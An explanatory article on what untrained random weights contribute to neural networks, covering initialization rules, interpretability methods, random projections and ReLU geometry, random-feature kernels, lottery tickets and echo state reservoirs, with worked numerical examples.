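# Untrained Random Weights That Do Useful Computation in Neural Networks

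## What random initial weights are and what is disputed about them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Before training begins, software sets most of those values at random. Training then changes them until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. In some experiments, researchers leave most of the random values unchanged and train only the rest, and the networks still perform far better than chance. Ordinary training also leaves parts of a network close to their initial values. Researchers disagree about what these unchanged or barely changed values contribute. The answer matters most to people who try to explain a network by examining its values, because they have to decide whether they can safely ignore those that still look random.

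### Layers, weights and training

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out a new list, with one entry from each of its units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, its bias. A simple nonlinear function then turns the sum into the unit's activation, which passes to the next layer. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of these units computes a = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the matrix of weights (one row per unit), b holds the biases and a holds the activations.

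Take a layer with two inputs, three units and all biases at zero. Suppose the random number generator has produced the six weights below.

| Unit | Weights | Sum and activation for input (2, 1) | Sum and activation for input (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −1.2 | −0.2 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| B | −0.3, 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.2 | −0.2 → 0 |
| C | 1.1, 0.4 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |

A single output unit with no ReLU adds up the three activations, weighted by 0.7, −0.4 and 0.3, which are also random. For the input (2, 1), the output is 0.7 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.70. Suppose the correct output is 1.

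Training by gradient descent starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, here half the squared error. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One update with a step size of 0.1 and the biases held at zero changes unit C's weights from 1.1 and 0.4 to 1.118 and 0.409, and unit B's from −0.3 and 0.8 to −0.324 and 0.788. The output weights become 0.7, −0.394 and 0.378, and the output rises to about 0.94. Real training repeats this over many examples and many thousands of steps.

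Training did not change unit A's weights, because the unit was inactive on this input and small changes to its weights could not affect the loss. But on the input (2, 0.5), unit A is active and adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the output, so its untrained weights still affect what the network computes.

### Drawing the initial weights

The units in a layer need different starting weights, which random numbers provide. If the units all started with the same weights, they would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. The size of the random weights also matters, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives the appropriate size for networks that use ReLU.

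Their argument follows the variance of the sums from layer to layer. If a unit has n inputs and its weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of its sum is n times the variance of a weight times the average squared input. Those inputs come from the previous layer's ReLU, which sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so their average square is half the variance of the previous layer's sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w). Over many layers, the signal shrinks exponentially if this factor is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. Setting the factor to exactly one gives Var(w) = 2/n. The software draws each weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n), and sets the biases to zero. With n = 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the six weights in the table are a typical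 sample.

An earlier rule by Glorot and Bengio assumed linear units and gave a variance of 1/n. He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network learned under either rule, but a 30-layer network learned only under their own. They also calculated that in one well-known 10-layer design, a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would make the training signal near the input about 17,000 times weaker than under their rule. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, instead used Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.02 for most of the matrices in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, drew the initial weights from a uniform distribution.

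People design the distribution of initial weights, and a random number generator draws one sample from it. The design keeps signals at a workable size but contains no information about the tasks a network might learn. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) note in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* that an untrained network performs no better than chance.

### Explaining a network from its weights

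Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) distinguishes activation-based methods, which run the network on many inputs and study how its units respond, from weight-based methods, which inspect the weights directly. Weights are attractive to study because they don't change with the input. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program.

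Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, each meant to be one mechanism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split 24 weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple parts, of which an average of 205 were in use at each position in a text. The parts do not add up exactly to the original weights, and the method treats the remainder as always removable. Removing it raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72, a level the researchers estimate the original model had reached after about 82% of its training. The remainder is whatever the parts failed to capture. It is not the same as leftover initialization, because random starting values could just as well be inside the parts.

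The idea that part of a network is not worth explaining predates this method. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that many parameters take no part in a network's computation. It proposes thinking of a trained network as a core algorithm plus some "noise" that is not important to interpret. Other researchers had trained a small transformer to do modular addition (clock arithmetic), and deleting certain parts of it improved its performance, which is evidence that such noise exists. But "noise" here means material that does not help on the training data, which the 2024 proposal uses to check whether two sets of weights compute the same thing. People often assume without argument that whatever still looks like initialization must also be noise of this kind.

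If most weights in a matrix were still close to their random initial values and did nothing useful, an interpreter could save a lot of work by subtracting those values and studying what is left. Some weights are useless, but not all of them come from initialization. In the one-layer transformer studied in Transformer Circuits Thread, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never followed it in the training data. This happened because the model had to squeeze many connections through a small number of dimensions. Pruning the least effective 70% of that model's connections raised its loss by only 0.01.

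Zhong and Andreas built transformers whose inner layers stay frozen at their random initial weights. They trained only the layers that encode the input and decode the output, and the models solved several algorithmic tasks perfectly. This is a reason to worry about subtracting the random-looking part of a model's weights, because doing so here would remove all of the inner layers. Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting parameter matrices without looking at behavior on natural data may be a fundamentally limited way to characterize what a model has learned.

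### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A network can work surprisingly well when its random weights stay frozen at their initial values and training changes only other parameters. Frankle and colleagues froze every weight in a 110-layer image classifier and trained only a scale and a shift for each unit's signal, which made up 0.48% of the parameters. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Guessing gives 10%, and full training gave 93.3%.

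That result does not settle whether the random weights left over in an ordinarily trained network do anything. In a frozen network, the trained parameters have to work with the random ones. Ordinary training can change any weight, so the weights it leaves alone may be ones that make no difference. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, tested this on a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They computed how the final parameters depended on the initial ones. Along about 3,000 directions (combinations of parameters that change together), a small change to the initial values produced almost exactly the same change in the final values, so training had left nearly two-thirds of the parameter space alone.

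They then nudged the trained network along those directions. Its predictions on new digits hardly changed. On images of pure white noise, the nudges had about as much effect as nudges in any other direction, and on digits with inverted colors they were no longer much weaker than the others. The network is tiny, and the proportions may not carry over to a large language model, but its leftover initial values clearly mattered on strange inputs despite being irrelevant on familiar ones. A check on the training data alone would have missed this, so the shortcut can mislead someone who wants to predict how a system behaves in unusual conditions.

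Whether the particular draw matters is a separate question, and it has two versions. Before training, one draw might lead to a better network than another. After training, replacing a layer's initial weights with a fresh draw from the same distribution might make the network fail, because the rest of it has adapted to the old values. A network could train equally well from any draw and still depend completely on the one it was trained with. Resetting a trained layer to its own original values is therefore a different test from giving it new random values. Resetting to the original values often does little harm, according to work by Zhang and colleagues that Frankle and colleagues cite.

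Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht open *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) with an old joke. Gerald Sussman, then a novice, explains that he has wired his neural net at random so that it will have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, shuts his eyes "so that the room will be empty." A randomly wired net still has preconceptions, although nobody chose them.

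### Four views of what random weights contribute

Rahimi and Recht are among the main proponents of the view that random features need only a trained readout. In this view, a large enough collection of random nonlinear units already contains what a task requires, and training only has to find the right weighted sum. In the tiny layer above, for example, output weights of −2.5, 5 and 0 give 1 for the input (2, 1) and −1 for (2, 0.5), with all six random weights unchanged. Herbert Jaeger in 2001 and Wolfgang Maass and colleagues in 2002 independently applied the idea to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*).

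Others hold that training can consist only of selecting among random weights. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) restates, is that a sufficiently oversized random network contains a smaller network that performs well without any training of its weights. Finding this smaller network means learning a mask that sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues each reached high accuracy on image classification this way.

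The view that useful features must be learned opposes both. Its supporters accept that random units can do something, but argue that they are far too inefficient on many problems and that good performance comes from training the units themselves to depend on the task. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir argued for this mathematically in 2019. Drawing on earlier work, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow say in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) that networks whose weights barely leave their initial values generally perform worse than those whose weights change substantially. In earlier experiments on image classifiers, however, Thamm and colleagues found that performance on new data was best somewhere between these two extremes.

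These three views mostly concern networks that researchers built to contain frozen weights. The view that random-looking structure in trained weights is noise concerns ordinary trained networks, and it is the only one that would justify ignoring part of the weights when interpreting a network. Thamm and colleagues compared trained weight matrices with purely random ones and found that most of a trained matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, had the statistics of a random matrix. They took this bulk to be left over from initialization, with the learned information in a few large values outside it. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) likewise treats the random part as noise whose removal should barely affect accuracy.

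Thamm and colleagues point out that weights that look random may still have been learned. If a network perfectly copied another network whose weights are random, it would have learned everything there was to learn, but its weights would still pass every test of randomness.

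## Random projections preserve the information in their input

A network with frozen random layers can do a task only if those layers preserve the information the task depends on. Multiplying a list of numbers by a random matrix gives a new list in which every entry mixes all the original ones. If the matrix is Gaussian and has at least as many rows as columns, then with probability one, solving a system of linear equations recovers the original list exactly. A random matrix can also make the list much shorter while keeping the distances between data points almost unchanged.

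### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the basic result in 1984, and Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, gives the modern statement. Take any n points and any ε between 0 and 1. Then some map f sends the points to lists of m numbers, with m proportional to log(n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

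(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖².

Multiplication by a random matrix works as f. *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) sketches the proof for a matrix R with m rows whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/m. Let v = x − y. Each entry of Rv is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance ‖v‖²/m. The entries of Rv are independent because they come from different rows of R. The squared length of Rv is therefore a sum of m independent squared Gaussians, and its expected value is ‖v‖².

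The sum of those squares is usually close to its average, even though any one square can be far from its own. The sum's standard deviation is √(2/m) times its mean, or about 3% when m is 2,000. The chance that the sum is off by more than a fraction ε is at most 2·exp(−m(ε²/4 − ε³/6)), which falls exponentially as m grows. The chance of an error that large in at least one of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs is at most this bound times the number of pairs. Since the number of pairs grows only as n², m has to grow only with the logarithm of n to keep that chance small.

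*Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) gives an explicit constant, due to Achlioptas, for the number of dimensions a random projection needs. With m = 2 ln(2/δ)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3) dimensions, the chance that the squared distance between one pair of points changes by more than a fraction ε is below δ. For n points, setting δ to 2/n² gives m = 4 ln(n)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3). With 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, this is 36.84/0.01733, or 2,126 dimensions, but at that size the bound proves only that a suitable matrix exists. For a 99% chance that a single random draw works for all 50 million pairs, 2,657 dimensions are enough.

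The formula does not depend on how many coordinates the points started with, so 2,126 dimensions are enough for 10,000 points whether each has ten thousand coordinates or ten million. A million points would need 3,189 dimensions. Halving the permitted distortion to 10% has a larger effect, raising the requirement for 10,000 points to 7,895.

Freksen points out that the matrix can be drawn before the data exist, and that it also roughly preserves dot products, with an error of at most ε‖x‖‖y‖. Dot products matter for neural networks because each unit computes one from its weights and its inputs. A unit with weights Rw that receives Rx computes nearly the same sum as a unit with weights w that receives x. A trained layer can therefore adapt to a random projection in front of it without undoing the projection.

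### What a random ReLU layer does to distances and angles

In a neural network, ReLU then sets about half of a random layer's outputs to zero. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, worked out the effect on pairs of inputs. In a wide layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, two inputs at an angle θ produce outputs at an angle θ′, where

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

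The table applies this to two inputs of equal length, with weights of variance 1/m in a layer of m units.

| Angle between inputs | Angle between outputs | Squared distance left after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9.8° | 48% |
| 45° | 40.9° | 42% |
| 90° | 71.4° | 34% |
| 180° | 90° | 25% |

The overall shrinkage depends on the scale of the weights, and doubling their variance would double every figure in the last column. The differences between the rows come from ReLU. Each unit is on for inputs on one side of a random boundary through the origin and off for the rest. Two inputs separated by a small angle are on the same side of nearly every unit's boundary. About half the units are on for both inputs and preserve their difference, while the other half output zero for both, so half of the squared distance remains. Two opposite inputs, x and −x, never share an active unit. Before ReLU,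 a unit's sums for them are s and −s, which differ by 2|s|. After ReLU, one output is |s| and the other is zero, a difference of |s|, so a quarter of the squared distance remains.

A sign error in one formula originally led Giryes and colleagues to conclude that a random layer shrinks the distance between two inputs less when the angle between them is large. This would make a random layer a helpful first step in classification if images of different objects tend to be at larger angles than images of the same object. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) corrected the sign and concluded that random layers do not favor the separation of classes. Giryes and colleagues accepted the correction in an *Erratum* (2020), which says that it affects only one of their claims. Their formula for angles was correct, and it shows that a random ReLU layer compresses the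 geometry of the data but preserves the order of the angles between inputs.

A random network also treats all pairs of inputs at the same angle alike, whether or not they belong to the same class. Giryes and colleagues propose that training changes this by selectively widening some angles and narrowing others. Yet when they passed 30,000 pairs of images through a trained 19-layer classifier, the angles behaved much as they would in a random one. For pairs that started below 45°, they expected angles to shrink to about 66% of their original size after eight layers and 44% after sixteen, and the measured values clustered close to both figures. Average angles are evidently too coarse to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

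### How wide the layer has to be

The number of dimensions required by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma grows with the number of points, so the lemma can't be used for an infinite set such as all possible photographs of a face. Giryes and colleagues instead measure the size of the data set by its Gaussian mean width. This is how far the set extends in the direction of a random Gaussian vector, multiplied by the vector's length and averaged over many such vectors. If the data form L clusters that each vary in k directions, the width is at most about √(k + log L), however many pixels the images have. To preserve distances and angles, their theorem requires a number of units proportional to the fourth power of this width, or roughly k². They suspect that fewer units would be enough.

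They also prove that the input of such a layer can be recovered from its output, with an error proportional to the mean width divided by the square root of the number of units. The three-unit layer from the previous section shows why the number of units matters. For the input (2, 1), units B and C were active with outputs 0.2 and 2.6. That gives two equations, −0.3x + 0.8y = 0.2 and 1.1x + 0.4y = 2.6, whose only solution is x = 2 and y = 1. For the input (−1, 0), only unit B is active, with output 0.3. The layer produces the same output for (−2, −0.375), so the two inputs can't be distinguished later in the network. In a layer with many more units than the data have directions, about half the units are active for any given input, which usually gives more than enough equations to recover it.

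### Separating two classes with random layers

A linear readout can divide its inputs only along a flat boundary, so if it is the only trained part, keeping two classes apart is not enough. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proved that two random ReLU layers can rearrange two bounded classes so that a flat boundary separates them, provided there is a gap between the classes. But the width of the second layer might have to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) improved the dependence on dimension and extended the result to classes that are unbounded in some directions.

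Under their theorem, two sufficiently wide random layers make two classes linearly separable with high probability if the random biases cover a wide enough range and the classes meet three conditions. Each class must be a union of finitely many closed convex pieces. Every piece must be a positive distance from every piece of the other class. For each pair of pieces from different classes, the directions that lead from one piece to the other must not include two exactly opposite directions, even as a limit. Bounded pieces with a gap between them always meet this last condition.

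With everything else fixed, the width needed in each layer grows at most linearly with the number of dimensions that the differences between the classes span. But the bounds on both widths also contain a potentially enormous factor, exponential in (1 + R/δ)², where δ is the smallest gap and R measures how far the pieces are from the origin. When the gap is small compared with R, halving it roughly quadruples the exponent. Liu and Yang give no numerical value for the constants. They prove that a separating readout exists, but their theorem doesn't cover how many labeled examples it would take to find one or how well it would classify new data.

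In practice, small random layers can be enough to make classes separable by a flat boundary. Liu and Yang placed four thin ellipsoids in a 1,024-dimensional space, with diagonally opposite ones in the same class, so that no flat boundary could separate the classes. They then looked for the smallest pair of layers that made the classes separable in at least 190 of 200 random draws. The thinnest ellipsoids needed layers of 8 and 12 units, and the thickest needed 56 and 256. When they increased the number of dimensions the ellipsoids spanned from 32 to 512 but made them thinner to compensate, layers of 16 and 24 units were enough throughout.

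They also found a simple case in which random networks of any finite width and depth fail with probability one. One class is a horizontal strip that starts at a vertical line and runs forever to the right, and the other consists of two similar strips, one above it and one below. Far enough to the right, no unit switches on or off between the top strip and the bottom one. The network is linear there apart from a constant, so it sends a point in the middle strip exactly halfway between the outputs for a point above and a point below. No flat boundary can separate the halfway point from both of the others. Two units with hand-picked weights can separate the classes by computing the distance from the center line.

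### Reconstructing images from frozen random encoders

In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders* (2025), Thomas, Ramani and colleagues directly tested how much of an image remains after random layers. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from that list. They kept the encoder's random weights fixed and decoded images from its output. Across three data sets, six sizes of the compressed list and 28 ways of initializing the weights, the random encoder captured "broad structural themes" of the images.

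In an earlier experiment, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) trained decoders to rebuild images from the internal activations of trained and untrained classifiers. The reconstructions were more accurate when the classifier was untrained, because training a classifier discards details that do not help to name the object. An encoder trained for reconstruction did much better than either. Such experiments can somewhat overstate how much information the encoder keeps, since a trained decoder also learns what images in the data set usually look like and can fill in missing parts.

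### Collapse in deep random networks

Each ReLU layer slightly compresses the angles between inputs, and the effect accumulates with depth. Applying the angle formula ten times shrinks a 90° angle to about 29°, but a 10° angle only to about 8.4°. With enough layers, all inputs end up pointing in nearly the same direction. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) studies how fast this happens. In infinitely wide layers, the angle falls in proportion to one over the depth. In layers of finite width n, random fluctuations shrink it by a further factor of about exp(−1/n) per layer, so it eventually falls exponentially. The difference becomes large once the number of layers reaches about n.

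Jakub and Nica also trained 45 network designs ten times each on three sets of small images. Designs with a smaller predicted angle at initialization tended to be less accurate after training. This is weak evidence that the collapse caused the lower accuracy, because the designs also differed in depth and width, and each run went through the data only once. But it suggests that ordinary training does not quickly undo the collapse.

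### Information that is present but hard to use

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a randomly initialized transformer, with probability one, gives every possible prompt up to a fixed length a different final internal state, though two of these states can be almost indistinguishable. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing on. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

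The proof also sets no minimum distance between the states, so they could differ only in the twentieth decimal place. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from trained models, but their method needs the internal state at every position in the text and tries candidate tokens one position at a time. They left efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

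This difficulty can slow learning in a network that relies on random features, as experiments with Atari games show. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents whose first three layers were random and frozen, with only the later layers trained. Five such agents learned to play Pong at expert level, so the random layers must have preserved enough information about the ball and the paddles. But the agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero.

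Much of the trouble came from the bright, unchanging background that fills most of a Pong screen. It makes the encoder's outputs for different screens form a tight cluster far from zero. A unit in the next layer therefore tends to be on for every screen or off for every screen, and a unit that is always off receives no training signal. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in that layer were still active at the end of training. Norton then subtracted the average screen from every screen before encoding it, which removes no information because adding the average back would restore the original. With this change, 59 to 63 units stayed active, and every agent reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps. No agent had reached that score in 50 million steps on the unaltered screens.

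Subtracting the average screen let agents with random encoders learn Pong about as fast as agents with trained encoders did on unaltered screens. This did not clearly improve scores in Breakout, where the random encoder stayed far behind the trained one. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, but the difference in Pong is too large to explain by chance alone.

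## The view that random features need only a trained readout

Information that survives a random layer is useful only if the trained part of the network can extract it. Supporters of random features can explain mathematically what many random units compute together, and a computer can find the best readout in a single calculation.

### Random connections in the perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, wanted to explain how a brain could learn if its wiring at birth is largely random. The perceptron is a hypothetical machine with a retina of light-sensitive points. In its simplest version, each of many association units receives connections from points scattered at random over the retina. Some connections excite the unit, others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold. The association units send impulses to a few response units, which give the machine's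 answer. Learning changes only the strength of each association unit's output and leaves the random connections fixed.

This can work because similar images tend to activate the same units. Suppose every association unit has three excitatory connections to random points on a large retina and fires if at least two of those points are lit. An image that covers half the retina activates 50% of the units. If a second image covers the same points, it activates the same units. If it is the same size but overlaps half of the first image, 25% of all units respond to both, and if there is no overlap, none do. Strengthening the units that respond to one image therefore strengthens the response to images that overlap it.

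These percentages are averages over all possible wirings. A single machine only approximates them, but machines with more units come closer. Rosenblatt used averages of this kind to predict the machine's learning curves.

Overlap is a crude measure of similarity. A small square moved across the retina may no longer overlap its original position. Rosenblatt also acknowledged that the simple version would not compare outlines. Another version adds a layer in which each unit's connections cluster around a central point, which helps to detect contours. These connections are still random, but Rosenblatt improved their distribution.

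### Random units as samples of a kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel machines predict the output for a new input by comparing it with stored training examples, giving f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x). They can learn complicated functions, but N training examples have N² similarities among them, so the calculation is slow when N is large. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with random units.

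Their derivation applies to kernels that depend only on x − y. By Bochner's theorem, any continuous kernel of this kind with k(x, x) = 1 is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over vectors ω drawn from some probability distribution. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the entries of ω are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

The identity cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b separates x from y. Draw a random ω and let one unit compute cos(ω·x) and another sin(ω·x). Multiplying each unit's output for x by its output for y and adding the two products gives cos(ω·(x − y)), which on average equals the kernel. Now draw D such vectors, divide every output by √D and collect the outputs in a list z(x). Then

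z(x)·z(y) = (1/D) Σⱼ cos(ωⱼ·(x − y)) ≈ k(x, y).

The middle expression is an average of D independent samples, so its typical error falls as 1/√D. For two inputs at a distance of 1, the Gaussian kernel is 0.607, and a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.447. The typical error is 0.045 with 100 random vectors and 0.0045 with 10,000, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many vectors. Because every sample lies between −1 and 1, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), which is 1.3% for 1,000 vectors and an error of 0.1. Rahimi and Recht also proved a bound that holds for all pairs of points in a bounded region at once, which requires D to grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

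The readout is then a matter of ordinary statistics. Let Z be a matrix with one row of random features for each training example, and let y be the list of correct outputs. Ridge regression looks for the weights w that minimize

‖Zw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ is a positive number that penalizes large weights and so discourages the readout from fitting noise. The gradient is zero when (ZᵀZ + λI)w = Zᵀy, which gives the closed form

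w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy.

No other choice of readout weights does as well, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training also needs no step size and no repeated passes through the data. The finished model consists of the readout weights and the random vectors, whereas a kernel machine often has to keep much of its training set.

Rahimi and Recht compared this method with exact kernel machines, using published results. They also tried another type of random feature, which lays a randomly shifted grid over the input space and records the cell each input falls into. The closer two inputs are, the more likely they are to share a cell, so counting shared cells over many grids also approximates a kernel.

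| Data set | Random cosines and sines | Random grids | Exact kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (6,500 examples) | 3.6% error, 20 seconds | 5.3%, 3 minutes | 11%, 31 seconds |
| Census (18,000) | 5%, 36 seconds | 7.5%, 19 minutes | 9%, 13 minutes |
| Adult (32,000) | 14.9%, 9 seconds | 15.3%, 1.5 minutes | 15.1%, 7 minutes |
| Forest Cover (522,000) | 11.6%, 71 minutes | 2.2%, 25 minutes | 2.2%, 44 hours |

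On the Forest Cover dataset, random features worked well only after Rahimi and Recht chose a suitable kind. Smooth waves defined by 5,000 random vectors made five times as many errors as the exact kernel machine, while 50 random grids matched its accuracy in a hundredth of the time. They explain that smooth waves suit problems that can be solved by interpolating between examples, whereas Forest Cover requires something closer to memorizing them.

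Adding more units does not remove this dependence on the choice. As the number of units grows, the readout approaches a kernel machine whose measure of similarity was fixed before training. If that measure suits the task poorly, the readout will perform poorly too. Opponents of the view have proved lower bounds on the number of random units that some functions would then require.

### Reservoirs and the echo state property

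Random units can also supply memory. In an echo state network, which Jaeger (2001) introduced in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, a fixed random recurrent network receives a sequence of inputs u(1), u(2) and so on. Its list of activations, the state x, changes at every step according to

x(n + 1) = tanh(W_in u(n + 1) + W x(n)).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The matrices W_in and W are random and stay fixed. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, and training changes only the weights in that sum.

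Suppose a reservoir has two units with input weights 1 and −1, and W has the rows (0.5, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). If the state is (0.8, −0.6) and the next input is 0.5, the first unit's sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.14, and tanh(1.14) = 0.814. The second unit's sum is −0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.36, and tanh(−0.36) = −0.345. The table shows the states of this reservoir and an identical one that starts from (0, 0) as both receive the same two inputs.

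| Input | State after starting from (0, 0) | State after starting from (0.8, −0.6) | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | (0.462, −0.462) | (0.814, −0.345) | 0.37 |
| −0.2 | (0.213, 0.241) | (0.332, 0.399) | 0.20 |

The two states approach each other, so the starting point matters less and less. A network has the echo state property if its current state depends only on its input history. Formally, any two state sequences compatible with the same infinite input history must have the same current state. Jaeger compares the state to an echo of that history.

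The state still contains information about earlier inputs. If the first input had been −0.5 instead of 0.5, the reservoir that started from (0, 0) would have ended in the state (−0.548, 0.153) rather than (0.213, 0.241). A readout with weights of 1.20 and 1.02 converts those two states into −0.50 and 0.50, so it recovers the first input even though nobody designed the random weights to store it.

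### The spectral radius and fading memory

Whether a network has the echo state property depends mostly on the scale of W. If two copies of a reservoir in states x and x′ receive the same input, the input terms cancel, so the sums passed to tanh differ by W(x − x′). Multiplying by W scales the length of x − x′ by at most the largest singular value of W, and tanh never increases the distance. If that singular value is below 1, the states must converge. In the two-unit example it is 0.67, so every step reduces the distance by at least a third.

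This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. People more often use the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W, which describes how fast a vector grows or shrinks when W multiplies it repeatedly. Jaeger proved that a spectral radius above 1 rules out the echo state property if zero is a permitted input and the units may start in any state. Without input, the network moves away from zero, and its later state depends on its starting state.

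For networks between the two conditions, Jaeger relied on experience. Every standard network in the 2001 experiments with a spectral radius below 1 had echo states, and the usual recipe is to draw a random matrix and scale it to the desired spectral radius. But this is a rule of thumb, and echo states can also exist when the radius is above 1. A single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 has echo states if its inputs are always between 3 and 4, because strong inputs keep it on the flat part of the tanh curve, where differences between its states shrink.

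Echo states also imply fading memory, which means that a limited number of recent inputs, known precisely enough, determine the current state to a given precision. A network with this property can't hold a piece of information indefinitely, so no readout could use it to report whether a switch was ever pressed.

Maass, Natschläger and Markram, in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), developed the same idea to model circuits of spiking neurons in the brain. Their liquid state machine is named by analogy with a pool of water, whose ripples at any moment carry information about which pebbles fell in and when. A fixed circuit, the liquid, turns the input history into a state, and a memoryless readout turns each state into an output. Several readouts can use the same liquid for different tasks at once.

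Liquid state machines can provably approximate any process with fading memory whose behavior does not depend on when it starts, provided two conditions hold. The components available for building the liquid must be able to distinguish different input histories, and the readouts must be flexible enough to turn the liquid's states into the required outputs. These assumptions are generous, because a single weighted sum is not always that flexible and the theorem sets no limit on the liquid's size. But the liquid does not have to be built for the task, which is the main claim of the random-features view.

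### Training a reservoir by linear regression

To train an echo state network, one feeds in a sequence with known correct outputs, discards the first states because they still depend on the starting point, and fits the output weights by linear regression on the remaining states. Jaeger trained a reservoir of 100 units in which 95% of the recurrent weights were zero and the others were 0.4 or −0.4. The input was a sine wave and the target was half its seventh power. After training on 300 steps, with the first 100 discarded, the network had a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on new steps. This shows that random units can combine into a new nonlinear function, but it is little evidence about memory because the target depends only on the current input.

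Predicting a chaotic signal is a much better test. In *Harnessing nonlinearity*, Jaeger and Haas (2004) used a 1,000-unit reservoir with a spectral radius of 0.8 to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard benchmark. They fitted the 1,000 output weights to 2,000 steps of the signal, then let the network run on its own. Its error 84 steps ahead was 700 times smaller than that of the best earlier methods, and the error of a refined version was 2,400 times smaller. They attribute this accuracy to the reservoir's large memory, which under certain conditions covers about as many past inputs as the reservoir has units.

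They also applied the method to distorted radio signals. They used a reservoir of 46 units so that it would have 47 trained parameters, the same number as each of three conventional methods. When the background noise was low, the reservoir made about a hundred times fewer errors than those methods. These results were impressive for 2004, when methods for training all of a recurrent network's weights were slow and often settled on poor solutions. They do not show how reservoirs compare with recurrent networks trained by later methods.

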